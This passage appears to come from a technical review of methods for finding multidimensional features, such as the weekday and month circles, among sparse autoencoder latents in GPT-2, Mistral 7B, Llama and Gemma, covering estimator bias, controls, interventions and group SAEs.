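bias ≈ (r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

For 40 rows, 40 columns and 10,000 points, the error is 0.11 bits (1,521 divided by about 13,863). That is nine times the true value for a ten-dimensional sphere. The error could also explain why the separable cloud in the artificial test scored 0.12 bits instead of zero.

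The formula assumes that every cell in use contains many points, which is false for rare clusters. The next table instead gives estimates calculated directly for two independent, normally distributed coordinates on the same grid. The true mutual information is zero in every row, and the firing rates are calculated for a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Share of tokens on which the cluster fires | Points in the cloud | Estimated mutual information (bits) |
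|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2.5 |

The separability index would be slightly lower than these figures because it is the lowest of 1,000 estimates. Even so, 100 points of pure noise score about as high as a perfect circle with unlimited data. The noise scores this high in all four planes, so averaging across them lowers the circle's score but not the noise's.

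The mixture index corrects very little of this. With few points, the best of many possible bands will contain a larger share of them by chance, which raises the index and lowers the score. But if the share in the band rose from 8% to 20%, the score would fall by only about an eighth.

The bias raises the scores of rare clusters, but this does not make up for the disadvantage rare features have in the earlier stages of the search. Rare clusters of noise gain just as much as rare clusters that represent a feature, so the real features become harder to pick out at the top of the list. Common features fall behind both kinds of rare cluster.

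The bias is avoidable. In one simulation with 256 possible responses, Ince and colleagues found that it became negligible with 32 samples per response. Each grid cell corresponds to one possible response, so a 40 by 40 grid would need about 51,000 points. A cluster with fewer points could use a coarser grid. Other options are to draw the same number of points from every cluster, or to shuffle one coordinate among the points, recompute the mutual information and subtract the result from the original value. Ince and colleagues note that bias correction adds random error and can weaken a simple test for whether any dependence exists, but they consider it essential for comparing amounts of information between experiments. Ranking clusters is such a comparison, and the procedure that Engels and colleagues describe has no correction.

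### Tokens on which no latent fires

Before scoring a cluster, the search drops every token on which none of the cluster's latents fires. Otherwise, nearly all the points would sit at zero. But dropping these tokens also creates dependence between unrelated latents, an effect called Berkson's paradox. In a cluster of two latents, for example, if one doesn't fire on a remaining token, the other must have fired.

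Suppose two latents have perpendicular decoder directions and each fires on 10% of tokens, independently of the other. At least one of them fires on 19% of tokens, and the search keeps only these. Among them, the first latent fires alone on 47%, the second alone on 47%, and both fire on 5%. The mutual information along the latents' own axes is then 0.75 bits, although over the whole text it is zero. The effect grows as the latents become rarer:

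| Firing rate of each latent | Apparent mutual information (bits) | Share of points on one latent's axis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 33% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 47% |
| 1% | 0.96 | 50% |

Searching other angles would not lower the separability index much. Away from the latents' own axes, both coordinates change whenever either latent's strength changes, which makes them more dependent.

The mixture index detects this case, because a band along either axis contains a third to a half of the points. But the ranking multiplies the two indices, so a high separability index can make up for a poor mixture index. The pair of latents that fire on 1% of tokens would score 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48, almost the same as the 0.49 for the cluster with a perfect ring in one of its four planes. Requiring each index to pass its own threshold would exclude the pair and keep the ring, as long as the mixture index threshold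 was well below 50%.

#### Mixtures of many parts

A threshold would not catch a mixture with many parts, because the mixture index is the share of points in the best band, which falls as the points divide among more lines. Suppose seven unrelated latents have decoder directions spread evenly around a plane, fire equally often and never fire together. Their points form seven rays from the centre. If their strengths vary uniformly from zero to some maximum, a band along one ray contains about 20% of the points, compared with 22% for a perfect circle. That 20% consists of the seventh of the points on that ray and some weak firings of the other latents near the centre. The separability index is also well over one bit, so the seven rays pass both tests.

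Under the definition, this cloud is a mixture, since any positive share of points on a line is enough. The index misses this because it measures the size of the largest such part rather than how much of the cloud all such parts make up together. An index that repeatedly removed the best band and searched the remaining points would do better here, since a few bands would account for most of the rays but only for pieces of a sphere or a filled disc. However, it would also remove a thin circle one short arc at a time, so someone would still need to look at the plot.

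Clustering by decoder direction makes this kind of false positive more likely because it selects latents whose directions are close together. If seven latents pointed in seven perpendicular directions, a plane along two of them would place the points of the other five at zero, and the mixture index would be very high. The rays fan out within one plane only when the directions share a few dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi found that clusters usually have more latents than dimensions. O'Neill and colleagues recognised that their topic families were mixtures from the straight lines in the plots. A ranking by the two indices could have missed this.

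### Seven separate points on a ring

The best-known result of the search is a borderline case. Engels and colleagues point out that in the plots of both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the weekdays form seven patches at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. One could describe this as a single two-dimensional feature or as seven one-dimensional features that happen to lie on a ring.

Any finite set of exact values is a mixture, however the model arranges them, so the strict definition treats seven exact points as seven features. The strict definition is of little use for days, months or notes of the musical scale, because it would exclude every such feature. In real activations, the values are blurred and the classification depends on the indices.

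The mixture index differs little between a set of discrete values and a continuous circle. If the values are equally common and lie exactly at the corners of a regular polygon, the best band contains 29% of the points for seven days and 25% for twelve months, compared with 22% for a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues note that continuity would lower the mixture index, but their definitions do not require continuity. In their artificial clouds, they took a score of 25.90% to indicate a likely mixture, and by that standard an ideal heptagon would also count as one. The real weekday cluster differs from this ideal because its points vary in strength and its days are not equally frequent, and its score also includes other planes.

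The separability index is about two bits for the heptagon formed by the days of the week, but seven unrelated words could score as high without forming a ring. Suppose a cluster contained latents for seven such words, each of which produced one tight patch in the plane. At most angles, the patches would fall in different rows and columns, so a point's column would identify its word and therefore its row. The mutual information would then be log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, and even at the angle that minimizes it, it would usually stay near two. The index would be low only if the patches formed something like a rectangular grid, with one independent property along each side.

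In a note for Anthropic, written partly in response to Engels and colleagues, Olah distinguishes two ideas that are often conflated under the term "linear representation". The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, and the second is that features add together and a feature's intensity scales its vector. He considers the second much more important, and it allows multidimensional features. Each point on such a feature traces a ray as its intensity grows, and the rays together form something like the cones in GPT-2. A multidimensional feature is then a continuous family of one-dimensional features, none of which has a special status.

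On this view, whether weekdays are one feature or seven depends on whether some of the rays are special and whether there is anything between them. Weekdays do have seven special rays, since text names only seven days, and this favours counting seven features. Olah suggests that continuity would be evidence for a single feature. If a model represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the space between the days would have a meaning. He treats this as some evidence rather than a test, and he doubts that his definitions will last.

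The calendar order is also evidence for a single feature. Seven items can be arranged around a ring in 360 ways, ignoring rotations and reflections, so seven unrelated features would be unlikely to end up in the right order by chance. But the order could arise without a continuous circle. A model might represent each day with its own direction, with adjacent days having more similar directions because they occur in similar contexts. That would produce the same ring of seven patches and leave the space between them unused.

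Neither index uses the order, because neither considers which token produced each point. They also can't measure continuity unless the text contains intermediate values, which are rare for weekdays in ordinary text. Engels and colleagues had to write phrases such as "very late on Tuesday" to test whether Mistral 7B would place them between two days, and it did.

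## Choosing clusters by eye and confirming them by intervention

Engels and colleagues picked out their circles by looking at plots, then checked them with the separability and mixture indices. As they put it on their conference poster, "Our manually identified clusters score highly!" The search therefore depended on what a person can recognise in a plot. Judging whether a circle is real requires other evidence, mainly from changing the circle inside the model and watching the output.

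### What the inspection covered

In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues looked at roughly 500 of the 1,000 clusters, using the first four principal components of each. They reported three circles, or about one per 170 clusters inspected. In Mistral 7B, they looked at roughly 2,000 of about 2,700 clusters and reported two circles, or about one per 1,000.

The researchers plotted the half of the GPT-2 clusters, 500 in all, whose latents had the highest average cosine similarity with one another. This choice works against flat rings, which could form perfect clusters and still fall in the half that nobody plotted. If n decoder directions point evenly around a flat circle, they add up to zero, and the average cosine between two of them is −1/(n − 1). For seven latents this is −0.17, which is below the average of about zero for unrelated latents. If the directions instead form a cone, with half of each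 direction's squared length along the common axis, the average for seven latents is 0.42.

The indices partly make up for this, because the researchers computed them for all 1,000 clusters and then plotted the highest-scoring ones. They describe this ranking only for GPT-2, so it doesn't help with the roughly 700 Mistral clusters they did not look at.

### What a person can recognise in a plot

The weekday ring is easy to recognise by eye. It appears in a two-dimensional plot, each point is coloured by its token, and the tokens all name the same kind of thing and have an order everyone knows. That order is also unlikely to arise by chance, and even less likely for months than for days. Twelve items can form almost 20 million different rings, so a ring of months in calendar order is convincing without a statistical test.

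Suppose instead that a model arranged seven professions in a ring. Someone inspecting the plot would see seven coloured patches, much as with the weekdays. But professions have no agreed order, so they could not tell from the plot alone whether this was a ring or seven unrelated latents whose directions happen to spread out in a plane.

Colouring by token also assumes that the token determines the feature's value. A feature that tracks which character in a story is speaking can take different values on the same word, so the colours would be mixed throughout its plot. An inspector who expects a ring of related words could also easily overlook an abstract feature. For example, when Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents of a Llama-3.1-8B SAE by Ising couplings, one group varied with the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text, which they interpret as epistemic uncertainty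 (uncertainty due to limited knowledge). This group is less certain than the weekday circle, because they offer it as an example of how the search can generate hypotheses and report no intervention on it.

Features with more than two dimensions lose their shape in a flat plot. If points cover an ordinary sphere evenly, their projection fills a disc, with half of the points in the outer 13% of its radius. Someone inspecting the plot might mistake this for a thick circle. A sphere in four dimensions projects to an evenly filled disc with no distinctive structure. A torus made from two equal circles in perpendicular planes appears as a ring when projected onto either plane, but its points vary equally in all four directions. Principal component analysis therefore has no basis for choosing those two planes and will usually return tilted ones, in which neither ring is clear.

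A language model can read the examples instead of a person, but a search that keeps only the clusters the model can describe would still favour features that are easy to name. Levinson had Claude Sonnet 4.5 describe the text at each corner of the simplexes fitted to thirteen clusters in Gemma-2-9B, in 20 separate rounds per cluster. One cluster was rated high confidence, seven medium and five low, based on how consistent the descriptions were. A separate test measured whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the model's next token better than any single latent in the cluster did. Five clusters, three rated medium and two rated low, passed on at least one of two sets of samples. The cluster rated high failed, and the clearest positive result came from a cluster rated low. Thirteen clusters are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no reason to discard a cluster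 because its description is vague.

### Clusters that scored higher than the circles

Among the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the days of the week ranked 9th on the combined score, the years 15th and the months 28th. If the ranks were random, the chance of all three landing in the top 28 would be about 1 in 50,000. The score clearly responds to something these clusters share, but this is less surprising than it looks, because the score favours ring-like clouds and the researchers had picked the three clusters for being rings.

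The ranks also depend on how the two indices are combined. Engels and colleagues also tried sorting the clusters by each index separately and scoring each cluster by the minimum of its two positions. The days then ranked 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th, so the months must have ranked outside the top 50 on at least one index. Someone who stopped after the first 100 plots in this second ranking would have missed the circle of months.

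Under the combined score, eight clusters ranked above the days, and 25 of the top 28 were not among the three circles. The researchers published plots of the highest-scoring clusters, with points coloured once by the current token and once by the next token. Colouring by the current token showed clear patterns. In two clusters, labelled "such" and "B", the points also grouped to some extent by the next token, independently of the current one. For example, "such" often precedes "as" or "a", and a model that represents its prediction of the next token could produce a separate group for each case. The researchers consider this possible support for the idea that some clusters represent the model's beliefs about what follows.

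Nobody knows how many of these clusters are multidimensional features. An irreducible feature for related words would produce a clear pattern by token, but so would a group of unrelated latents that each respond to their own word. Such a group can also have a high separability index, as can a cloud with few points. To test a cluster, researchers would need a task that depends on the feature, which is hard to design without knowing what the feature represents.

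The search may well have found so little partly because Engels and colleagues failed to interpret some real features among the other 25 clusters in the top 28. Inspecting the plots can't distinguish between their other three explanations (too many dimensions, weak clustering or few features to find), because all three would produce plots without a ring.

They also concede that the indices give only a degree of reducibility, which may be subjective. A high rank is therefore a reason to investigate a cluster further, as they did with the weekdays.

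### Changing the day inside the model

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Pairing each of the seven days with durations of one to seven days gave 49 prompts, and a similar set for months had 144. They took the model's answer to be the day or month it scored highest, so random guessing would get about one in seven weekday prompts and one in twelve month prompts right.

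| Model | Weekday problems solved, of 49 | Month problems solved, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

The intervention is meant to make the model behave as if the prompt contained a different day. For example, the prompt might be "Two days from Monday is" and the replacement day Thursday. The researchers first fitted a probe, a linear map from the activation on the day's token to a point on a circle where the seven days are evenly spaced. They then moved the activation to Thursday's point and set everything outside the probe's plane to its average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

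They measured the result as the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. A difference of zero means the two answers are equally probable, and each decrease of 1 multiplies the new answer's probability relative to the original's by about 2.7.

At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, interventions with a probe fitted to the first five principal components of the activations gave an average difference of −2.58. The researchers also intervened in the plane that the clustering had found, defined by the second and third components of the weekday cluster. Activations from the prompts formed a circle in this plane too, and the average difference was −2.01. The new answer was typically about 13 times as probable as the original with the trained probe and 7.5 times as probable with the clustering plane.

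The comparison changed when Engels and colleagues applied the clustering plane and the trained probe to layer 6 without refitting. The clustering plane gave −2.32, slightly better than at its own layer, while the probe gave 0.029, essentially no preference for the new answer. They suggest that the SAE may have found a "truer" feature, or at least a more robust one. A more cautious explanation is that the probe could choose its plane from five components using only 49 prompts, and so picked up details specific to layer 8. The clustering plane came from a large body of ordinary text, so it could not adapt to those prompts.

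Either way, this is strong evidence that the weekday cluster in Mistral is not an accident of the clustering. But the clustering supplied only the plane, and the researchers needed the names of the days to find where each day lies in it. They also compared the plane only with trained probes. Interventions in the planes of other clusters would have shown how much of the effect is specific to this one.

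#### One feature or seven

The intervention does not show whether the weekdays are a single feature. If Mistral had seven separate directions that happened to lie in one plane, moving the activation from Monday's region to Thursday's would change the answer just as well.

In an experiment that went beyond the seven patches, the researchers used a trained probe at layer 5 of Mistral to move the activation to points all over the plane, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius, and recorded which day the model then ranked highest. They concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle. The result fits a single circular feature, but seven separate directions could also produce it. A model that compared each point with seven directions and chose the closest would also divide the plane into seven wedges, regardless of distance from the centre.

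#### Circles without a test

Engels and colleagues tested the clustering plane for only one of the five circles the search found. They also intervened on months in Mistral, and on days and months in Llama 3 8B, but they used trained probes, so these interventions do not test the planes that clustering found. The interventions worked well in early layers, where changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer's activation. They support the claim that the models use circles for calendar arithmetic.

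The three GPT-2 circles have no such support. GPT-2 solved 8 of the 49 weekday problems, one more than expected from guessing, and did worse than guessing on the month problems. Since GPT-2 can't do these tasks, they provide no evidence that it uses the circles for them. It may use the circles for something else, such as continuing a list of days, but showing this would require a different task. The circles are still in calendar order, so a clean shape doesn't prove that the model uses it for arithmetic.

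Confirming a feature by intervention requires a task, which adds to the bias towards familiar features. The researchers could write prompts about weekdays because they knew what the circle represented and how a correct answer should change. They could not have done the same for the clusters ranked above the weekday cluster. Features that are hard to recognise in a plot are also hard to confirm by intervention, even when the model relies on them.

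### Points between the days

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral's activations can fall between the seven patches by writing "very early on" and "very late on" before each day. In a plot of the activations, the early version of a day lay closer to the previous day and the late version closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

This test used a different plane from the one the clustering had found. The researchers projected layer 30 activations onto the first two principal components of the activations for the seven days, whereas the cluster came from layer 8. The result shows that Mistral can represent intermediate times late in its computation, but not that the points between the patches mean anything in the cluster's plane, 22 layers earlier.

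Even at layer 30, a point between two days might not lie on a continuous circle. The model could represent "very late on Tuesday" by combining separate Tuesday and Wednesday features, each at partial strength. An equal blend would lie midway between two corners of the heptagon, at 90% of the circle's radius. In a plot with any scatter, that point is hard to distinguish from one on the circle.

### Comparing clusters with random groups of latents

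Anyone who looks at thousands of plots will see some convincing shapes by chance. One can estimate how often by running the same search on random groups of latents, which are not expected to represent a single feature. Engels and colleagues, in their description of the search, compare the circles with the other clusters but not with random groups. Bhalla and colleagues check their groups for low-dimensional structure but also report no comparison with random groups.

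Levinson did compare real clusters with random ones, though for simplexes rather than circles. Thirteen real clusters passed the geometric screening, from two runs with 512 and 768 groups. Three random groups also passed, after the latents were divided at random into groups with the same distribution of sizes. If the random partitions also had 1,280 groups in total, the false-positive rate per group was about 0.2%.

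Even at that low rate, false positives can make up a large share of the accepted clusters, because few groups pass. If real clusters that represent no feature pass as often as random groups do, we would expect about three of the thirteen, or 23%, to be false positives. Because a count of three is very uncertain, the 95% interval for this share runs from about 5% to 67%.

Levinson put both kinds of group through further tests:

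| Test | Real clusters | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the simplex predicts the next token better than any single latent | 5 of 13 pass | 0 of 3 pass |
| Steering score | 0.118 to 0.419 (8 clusters) | 0.150 to 0.358 |
| Difference in predictions between corners, relative to within a corner | 1.017 to 1.987 | 1.108 to 1.329 |

Levinson measured the steering score by pushing the model's activations towards one corner of the simplex and having another language model judge whether the generated text matched that corner's description. The score is the share of matches, and it averaged 0.28 for the real clusters and 0.26 for the random groups. Only one real cluster beat the best random group. Without the random groups as a control, several of the real clusters would have looked like successful interventions. The weekday test is stricter because it predicts one particular answer out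 of seven, but it would also be more convincing with a control.

Levinson considers the prediction test the central result. But with so few random groups, the difference between five passes and none is weak evidence. If the five passes were distributed at random among the sixteen groups, there would be a 29% chance that no random group passed. The test also measures only whether several latents together hold more information than the best single one, which could be true of two unrelated features in the same cluster. Levinson raises this possibility for the cluster with the clearest result, which has 26 latents.

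#### A harder control

Random groups are probably too weak a control for clusters based on decoder direction, because latents drawn at random are nearly perpendicular and unlikely to form a ring as clustered ones can. The false-positive rate could therefore be higher among real clusters than among random groups. Two of the three random groups that passed were also larger, with 47 and 51 latents, while none of the thirteen real clusters had more than 26.

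Shuffling avoids this problem. It keeps a cluster's latents and decoder directions while reassigning each latent's strengths to random tokens, which breaks up any joint firing. But if each weekday latent fires only on its own day, there is almost no joint firing to break up. The shuffled points still lie on seven rays in the same directions, so the ring remains and only the match between rays and words is lost. Shuffling is a useful control for features whose latents fire together, but it can't show whether the shape of a tiled feature is meaningful.

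A better control would run the whole search on data without multidimensional features. The artificial benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would work because all its features are one-dimensional, so any cluster the search accepted would be a false positive. For the result to apply to a language model, the artificial directions would have to be about as crowded and unevenly arranged as real ones. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) takes a related approach for individual latents, using artificial counterparts called knockoffs to limit the share of false discoveries.

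The inspector should see real and control plots unlabeled and in random order. The control set has to be large because the inspection of GPT-2 accepted only 0.6% of clusters. If an inspector accepted none of 500 control plots, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.06% would take about 5,000 control plots with no acceptances. For the calendar circles, the order of the days and months already makes a chance result very unlikely. The large control set is needed for clusters with no known order to check against, like the other 25 in the top 28.

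## Comparing the search with structures found by other methods

Researchers have also found multidimensional structures without clustering latents, and these provide a rough check on what clustering misses. Such a structure is a demonstrated false negative only if someone ran a clustering search on the same model and layer and did not find it.

### Nine structures in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues found the curved shapes in Llama-3.1-8B by starting from labels. For six properties, they wrote a template sentence, such as one giving a person's age, and filled in many values. For the other three (formality, sentence length and political bias), they used existing or generated texts. They recorded the layer 19 activation on the last token of each text and plotted the principal components.

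The last column of the table shows which of the nine properties also appear among the circles that Engels and colleagues found by clustering in other models.

| Property | Reported shape | Texts | Steering test | Found by clustering in GPT-2 or Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Paraboloid (a bowl) | about 900 | Yes | No |
| Temperature | Line | 150 | Yes | No |
| Age | Line | 99 | Yes | No |
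| Geography | Branching tree | about 4,000 | No | No |
| Day of the week | Circle | 420 | Yes | Yes, in both |
| Year | Helix | 199 | Yes | Twentieth century only, in GPT-2 |
| Formality | Line | 1,000 | No | No |
| Sentence length | Line | 5,000 | No | No |
| Political bias | One continuous dimension | Varies | No | No |

Five of the nine structures are lines or vary along one dimension, so the search may have correctly returned nothing like them. A line that bends takes up a second dimension, but if it is nearly straight, its points hardly vary in that dimension and its separability index is close to zero.

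That leaves colour, days and years as clear candidates, and geography as a doubtful one. If the model gives each country its own direction, the tree is a mixture under the definition Engels and colleagues use, like the dog breeds in their example.

The example of years shows how clustering can find only part of a structure. Clustering found a circle of years in GPT-2, while the template sentences produced a helix in Llama. A helix looks like a circle when viewed along its axis, so a plot of two components can show the circle and hide the steady progression from earlier to later years. The two models may also represent years differently.

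Suppose, for illustration, that the models are interchangeable and that the nine properties are a random sample of what clustering ought to find. Clustering found two of the nine (22%), or two of the four if only the clear candidates count (50%). With so few items, the 95% intervals run from 3% to 60% and from 7% to 93%. Both estimates are probably too high because the two lists are not independent. Days of the week, for example, are an obvious subject for a template sentence and are also easy to recognise in a plot.

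#### Steering along the curves

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the model uses five of the shapes. For each shape, they kept enough principal components to explain 90% of the variance, sorted the texts into 5 to 10 bins by label, and computed the average position of each bin. They then marked 5 to 10 points on the straight line between each pair of neighbouring averages. They shifted the activation of a base sentence to match each point and recorded the probabilities of a few chosen words, which for temperature ranged from "freezing" to "burning".

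The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along each path. This is good evidence that Llama reads these properties from the subspaces. But as with the weekday intervention in Mistral, it does not show that each curve is a single feature, because a model with separate directions for "cold" and "hot" would also shift gradually from one word to the other.

A useful test would compare a path along the curve with a straight path through the middle of the shape. If the curve matters, the path from Monday to Thursday around the circle should pass through Tuesday and Wednesday more clearly than the path straight across. Bhalla and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

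### An age curve in Mistral 7B

Clustering by decoder direction has not been shown to miss any of the nine structures. Bhalla and colleagues compared the decoder directions of only nine chosen latents in Llama and did not cluster the whole dictionary.

Mistral 7B provides a closer test because Dalili and Mahdavi plotted activations from layer 8, which Engels and colleagues had clustered. Besides rings for days and months, they found a curve for age. Moving activations along this curve made the model favour "senior" over "child", so the model appears to use it. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters from that layer but reported only the circles for days and months.

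The age curve is therefore the best candidate for a real miss, but this isn't certain. The latents for age may be in one of the 700 clusters that nobody plotted, or in a cluster that the researchers saw but could not interpret. The curve may also bend too little to count as multidimensional. Researchers could settle much of this by listing the latents that fire on ages in the same SAE and checking which clusters contain them.

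Dalili and Mahdavi's results for months suggest that the search can find a structure but capture only part of it. They selected 77 latents in the SAE that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the 77 latents' total activation on those names. Some of the remaining 65 may represent other things, such as dates in general, but a cluster could still show a clear ring while leaving out much of what the SAE encodes about months.

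### Numbers and character counts

Other researchers have described structures that would be hard for the search to recognise. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies the trigonometric representations that models use for addition. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies a counting task, and Levinson describes its result as character counts that lie on curved manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues cite *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models represent periodic concepts as circles. Each of these structures would be a demonstrated false negative only if a clustering search of the same model and layer failed to return it.

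The search would have trouble with structures that take many dimensions. Suppose a model represented a number by its size and its position on four circles, one of which tracked the last digit, for a total of nine dimensions. Even if clustering put all the latents for numbers into one group, the GPT-2 procedure would score only planes from the first five principal components, which could fully contain at most two of the four circles.

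A character count depends on all the text since the last line break, so the same word can occur at any count. Colouring the plot by token would therefore hide the order of the points along the curve.

### Why a list of labelled structures is biased too

Each property in the Llama list has a scale, an order or a set of coordinates to plot it against. All six templates contain a numerical value or a time: a colour's hex code, a temperature, an age, a pair of coordinates, a time of day or a year. These values are easy to change without changing the rest of the sentence. Few people would think to write templates to study how a model represents sarcasm or the reliability of a witness, and it is unclear what values they would fill in.

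The list can therefore reveal misses only among familiar features, and clustering probably does worse on unfamiliar ones.

Templates also make a structure easier to see than it is in ordinary text. When only the temperature changes from one sentence to the next, the first few principal components almost have to reflect temperature. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) did not have this advantage. It hid a variable in a language model's training text. The variable's states formed a ring, and the text could move only between neighbouring states.

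The average activations for the states formed a circle, but the researchers saw that short-term memory could have produced it. Just after a switch, the activations may still contain traces of the previous state. Since the previous state is always a neighbour on the ring, each average would blend slightly with the averages on either side. Further analysis convinced them that the model does represent the ring in its exact order, but the ring was not the main shape in the first two principal components.

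They suggest that the ring is faint because the variable matters little for prediction. Each token gives only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state, and most of the activation represents ordinary features of language. A real feature with such a small effect could also be hard to find by clustering, since reconstructing it would barely reduce an SAE's loss.

The same short-term memory could contribute to rings in ordinary models, because texts often mention neighbouring days together and the activation on "Tuesday" may still contain information about Monday. A model with planted variables would be a good test of clustering. The ring that the search should return would be known in advance, so failing to return it would be a demonstrated false negative.

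### Groups found from joint firing

Grouping latents by Ising couplings, which measure how directly two latents affect each other's firing, requires neither labels nor similar decoder directions. In Llama, it found temperature, colour and political bias, three of the nine known properties. Bhalla and colleagues don't report whether the other six appeared.

None of these three matches the days, months and years that Engels and colleagues found by grouping latents by decoder direction. The methods could explain the difference, since grouping by joint firing suits continuous features and grouping by direction suits cycles with a few common values. But the searches also used different models and SAEs, so the methods may not be the reason.

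Unlike a labelled search, this approach can return structures that nobody had written a template for, such as the group for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Without a template, however, there is no labelled set of texts to confirm that group. Bhalla and colleagues show only these four groups, which is too few to estimate how often the method accepts a group that is not a feature. The method still favours frequent features with few dimensions, and it can misidentify a shared topic as a feature.

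### Triangles in Gemma

Levinson searches Gemma-2-9B for simplexes instead of circles. This search also clusters decoder directions, so it is not an independent check on the original search. But it uses k-subspace clustering, which sorts latents into a fixed number of groups so that each group lies close to one low-dimensional subspace. Two perpendicular latents can therefore belong to the same group, which a threshold on cosine similarity would prevent.

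Levinson first tested the whole procedure on a small model trained on data from five hidden processes. The procedure found all five and the correct number of corners for each. On new data, the average R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) was 0.61. However, every token in this data carried information from all five processes, so the test does not show whether the procedure can find a rare feature.

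For Gemma, Levinson used an SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 20, so the average group had 32 latents in one run and 21 in the other. Of the thirteen groups that passed the screening, eleven fitted a triangle and two a tetrahedron. Their descriptions involve grammatical roles, styles of text and how specific a reference is, but never the calendar. One group of five latents ranges over conversational, formal-technical and structured text. This group resembles the formality line in Llama, but it failed both versions of the prediction test.

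The case Levinson considers strongest has six latents, and its corners seem to represent the first, second and third person. Steering between the first and third person produced matching text in 67% of cases in one direction and 43% in the other. The second-person corner is much less convincing, because its description matched only 7% of the unsteered texts near it, even though most of the texts near any corner were near this one. Levinson suggests it may be a common default state. If so, only two corners have a clear meaning, and a single line between them could account for most of the structure.

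Looking for simplexes replaces the preference for circles with a preference for corners. Levinson fitted shapes with two to seven corners to the groups. A triangle would fit a ring poorly, so this search could easily discard the weekday circle.

### SAEs with built-in groups

A more direct approach is to train the SAE to form groups, which removes the need to cluster latents afterwards. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes several months of work on this idea that one of the researchers who found the calendar circles did with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann.

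They divided the latents into groups of equal size and changed the sparsity penalty. An ordinary penalty adds up the strengths of all the latents. A group penalty computes √(z₁² + z₂²) for each group of two latents and adds up the results. If two latents each fire with strength 1, the penalty is 2 when they belong to different groups but only 1.41 when they share one. Training therefore favors putting latents that fire together in the same group.

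The researchers tested this on artificial data with 1,600 near-circles in 200 dimensions, about 16 of which were present in each example. For comparison, they trained ordinary SAEs with 12,800 and 25,600 latents. These found the planes of the circles, but the larger SAE used about twice as many latents per circle as the smaller one, even though four per circle would have been enough.

The group SAEs had groups of two, and at first each group learned the same direction twice. This duplication lowers the penalty, because splitting a strength of 1 equally between two copies reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.71. An extra term in the loss made the directions in a group perpendicular, but the SAE still used several groups for each circle.

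Some of this splitting was unavoidable, because two latents can represent only the wedge between their directions, so covering a whole circle takes at least two groups. Larger groups could solve this, but any fixed size would suit some features better than others. Most features may need only one latent, and a feature with many dimensions may need more latents than a group contains.

The group SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2 reconstructed activations slightly better than an ordinary SAE at the same sparsity. Latents in the same group often fired on the same tokens and had related meanings. But when the researchers plotted the groups, they found no striking multidimensional structure. They thought they might have found the same examples by clustering the latents of an ordinary SAE.

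They also looked for the known circle of months, using only the 25 latents that responded most to the names of months, and found it in the third and fourth principal components for both types of SAE. Latents in the ordinary SAE mostly fired on single months, while many in the group SAE fired on several neighbouring ones. About half of the 25 latents in the group SAE shared a group with another of the 25. The group SAE was therefore somewhat closer to representing the whole plane, but looking at any one group would not have revealed the circle of months.

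To learn the groups, another experiment placed items as points in a plane. Items that occurred together attracted each other, and the rest repelled each other. When only one true pair occurred at a time, the method recovered the pairs. When independent pairs sometimes occurred together by chance, it still recovered them, but all the points together also formed a ring. The data contained no ring, so the shape came from the competing attraction and repulsion. Maps of latents based on joint firing could contain similar artefacts.

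The write-up ends with doubts about the whole approach, because a model may have more multidimensional features than the SAE has latents. For example, an SAE with one latent for every token can reconstruct the model's initial token vectors perfectly by firing a single latent each time. Training would then not push the SAE to represent the many shapes those vectors form together, such as the rough circle of weekdays.

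#### Learned subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi's Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) replaces each direction with a subspace. For each activation, it keeps only a fixed number of groups but lets each active group use several coordinates. A further penalty removes dimensions a group doesn't need, so groups can differ in size.

They also show why an ordinary sparsity penalty leads to extra latents. Suppose an SAE has two perpendicular directions for a plane, and the loss includes a penalty of λ for each unit of strength. The loss is then lowest when each direction's strength is λ below the value needed for exact reconstruction, because raising it further would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. The two shortfalls combine into an error of √2 λ, or about 1.41λ, along the diagonal. A new latent in that direction reduces the error at a rate of 1.41λ per unit of strength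 and adds only λ to the penalty, so it lowers the loss. The result does not apply to SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active instead of using this penalty.

For an idealised model with one feature, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA does best with a single group that covers the feature's whole subspace. In Mistral 7B, however, eight groups responded to the names of months, and the two main ones accounted for 67% of the eight groups' combined strength. One of those two contained the complete ring of months in calendar order. The ordinary SAE's figure of 28% is not directly comparable because it measures individual latents, but a search for the month feature would have fewer pieces to assemble with SASA.

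In GPT-2, with the same budget, SASA had less absorption within families of related concepts and predicted their members more accurately from a few coordinates, but its reconstruction was worse. Some of what it fails to reconstruct could be rare features, because SASA still minimises an average error, to which rare features contribute little.

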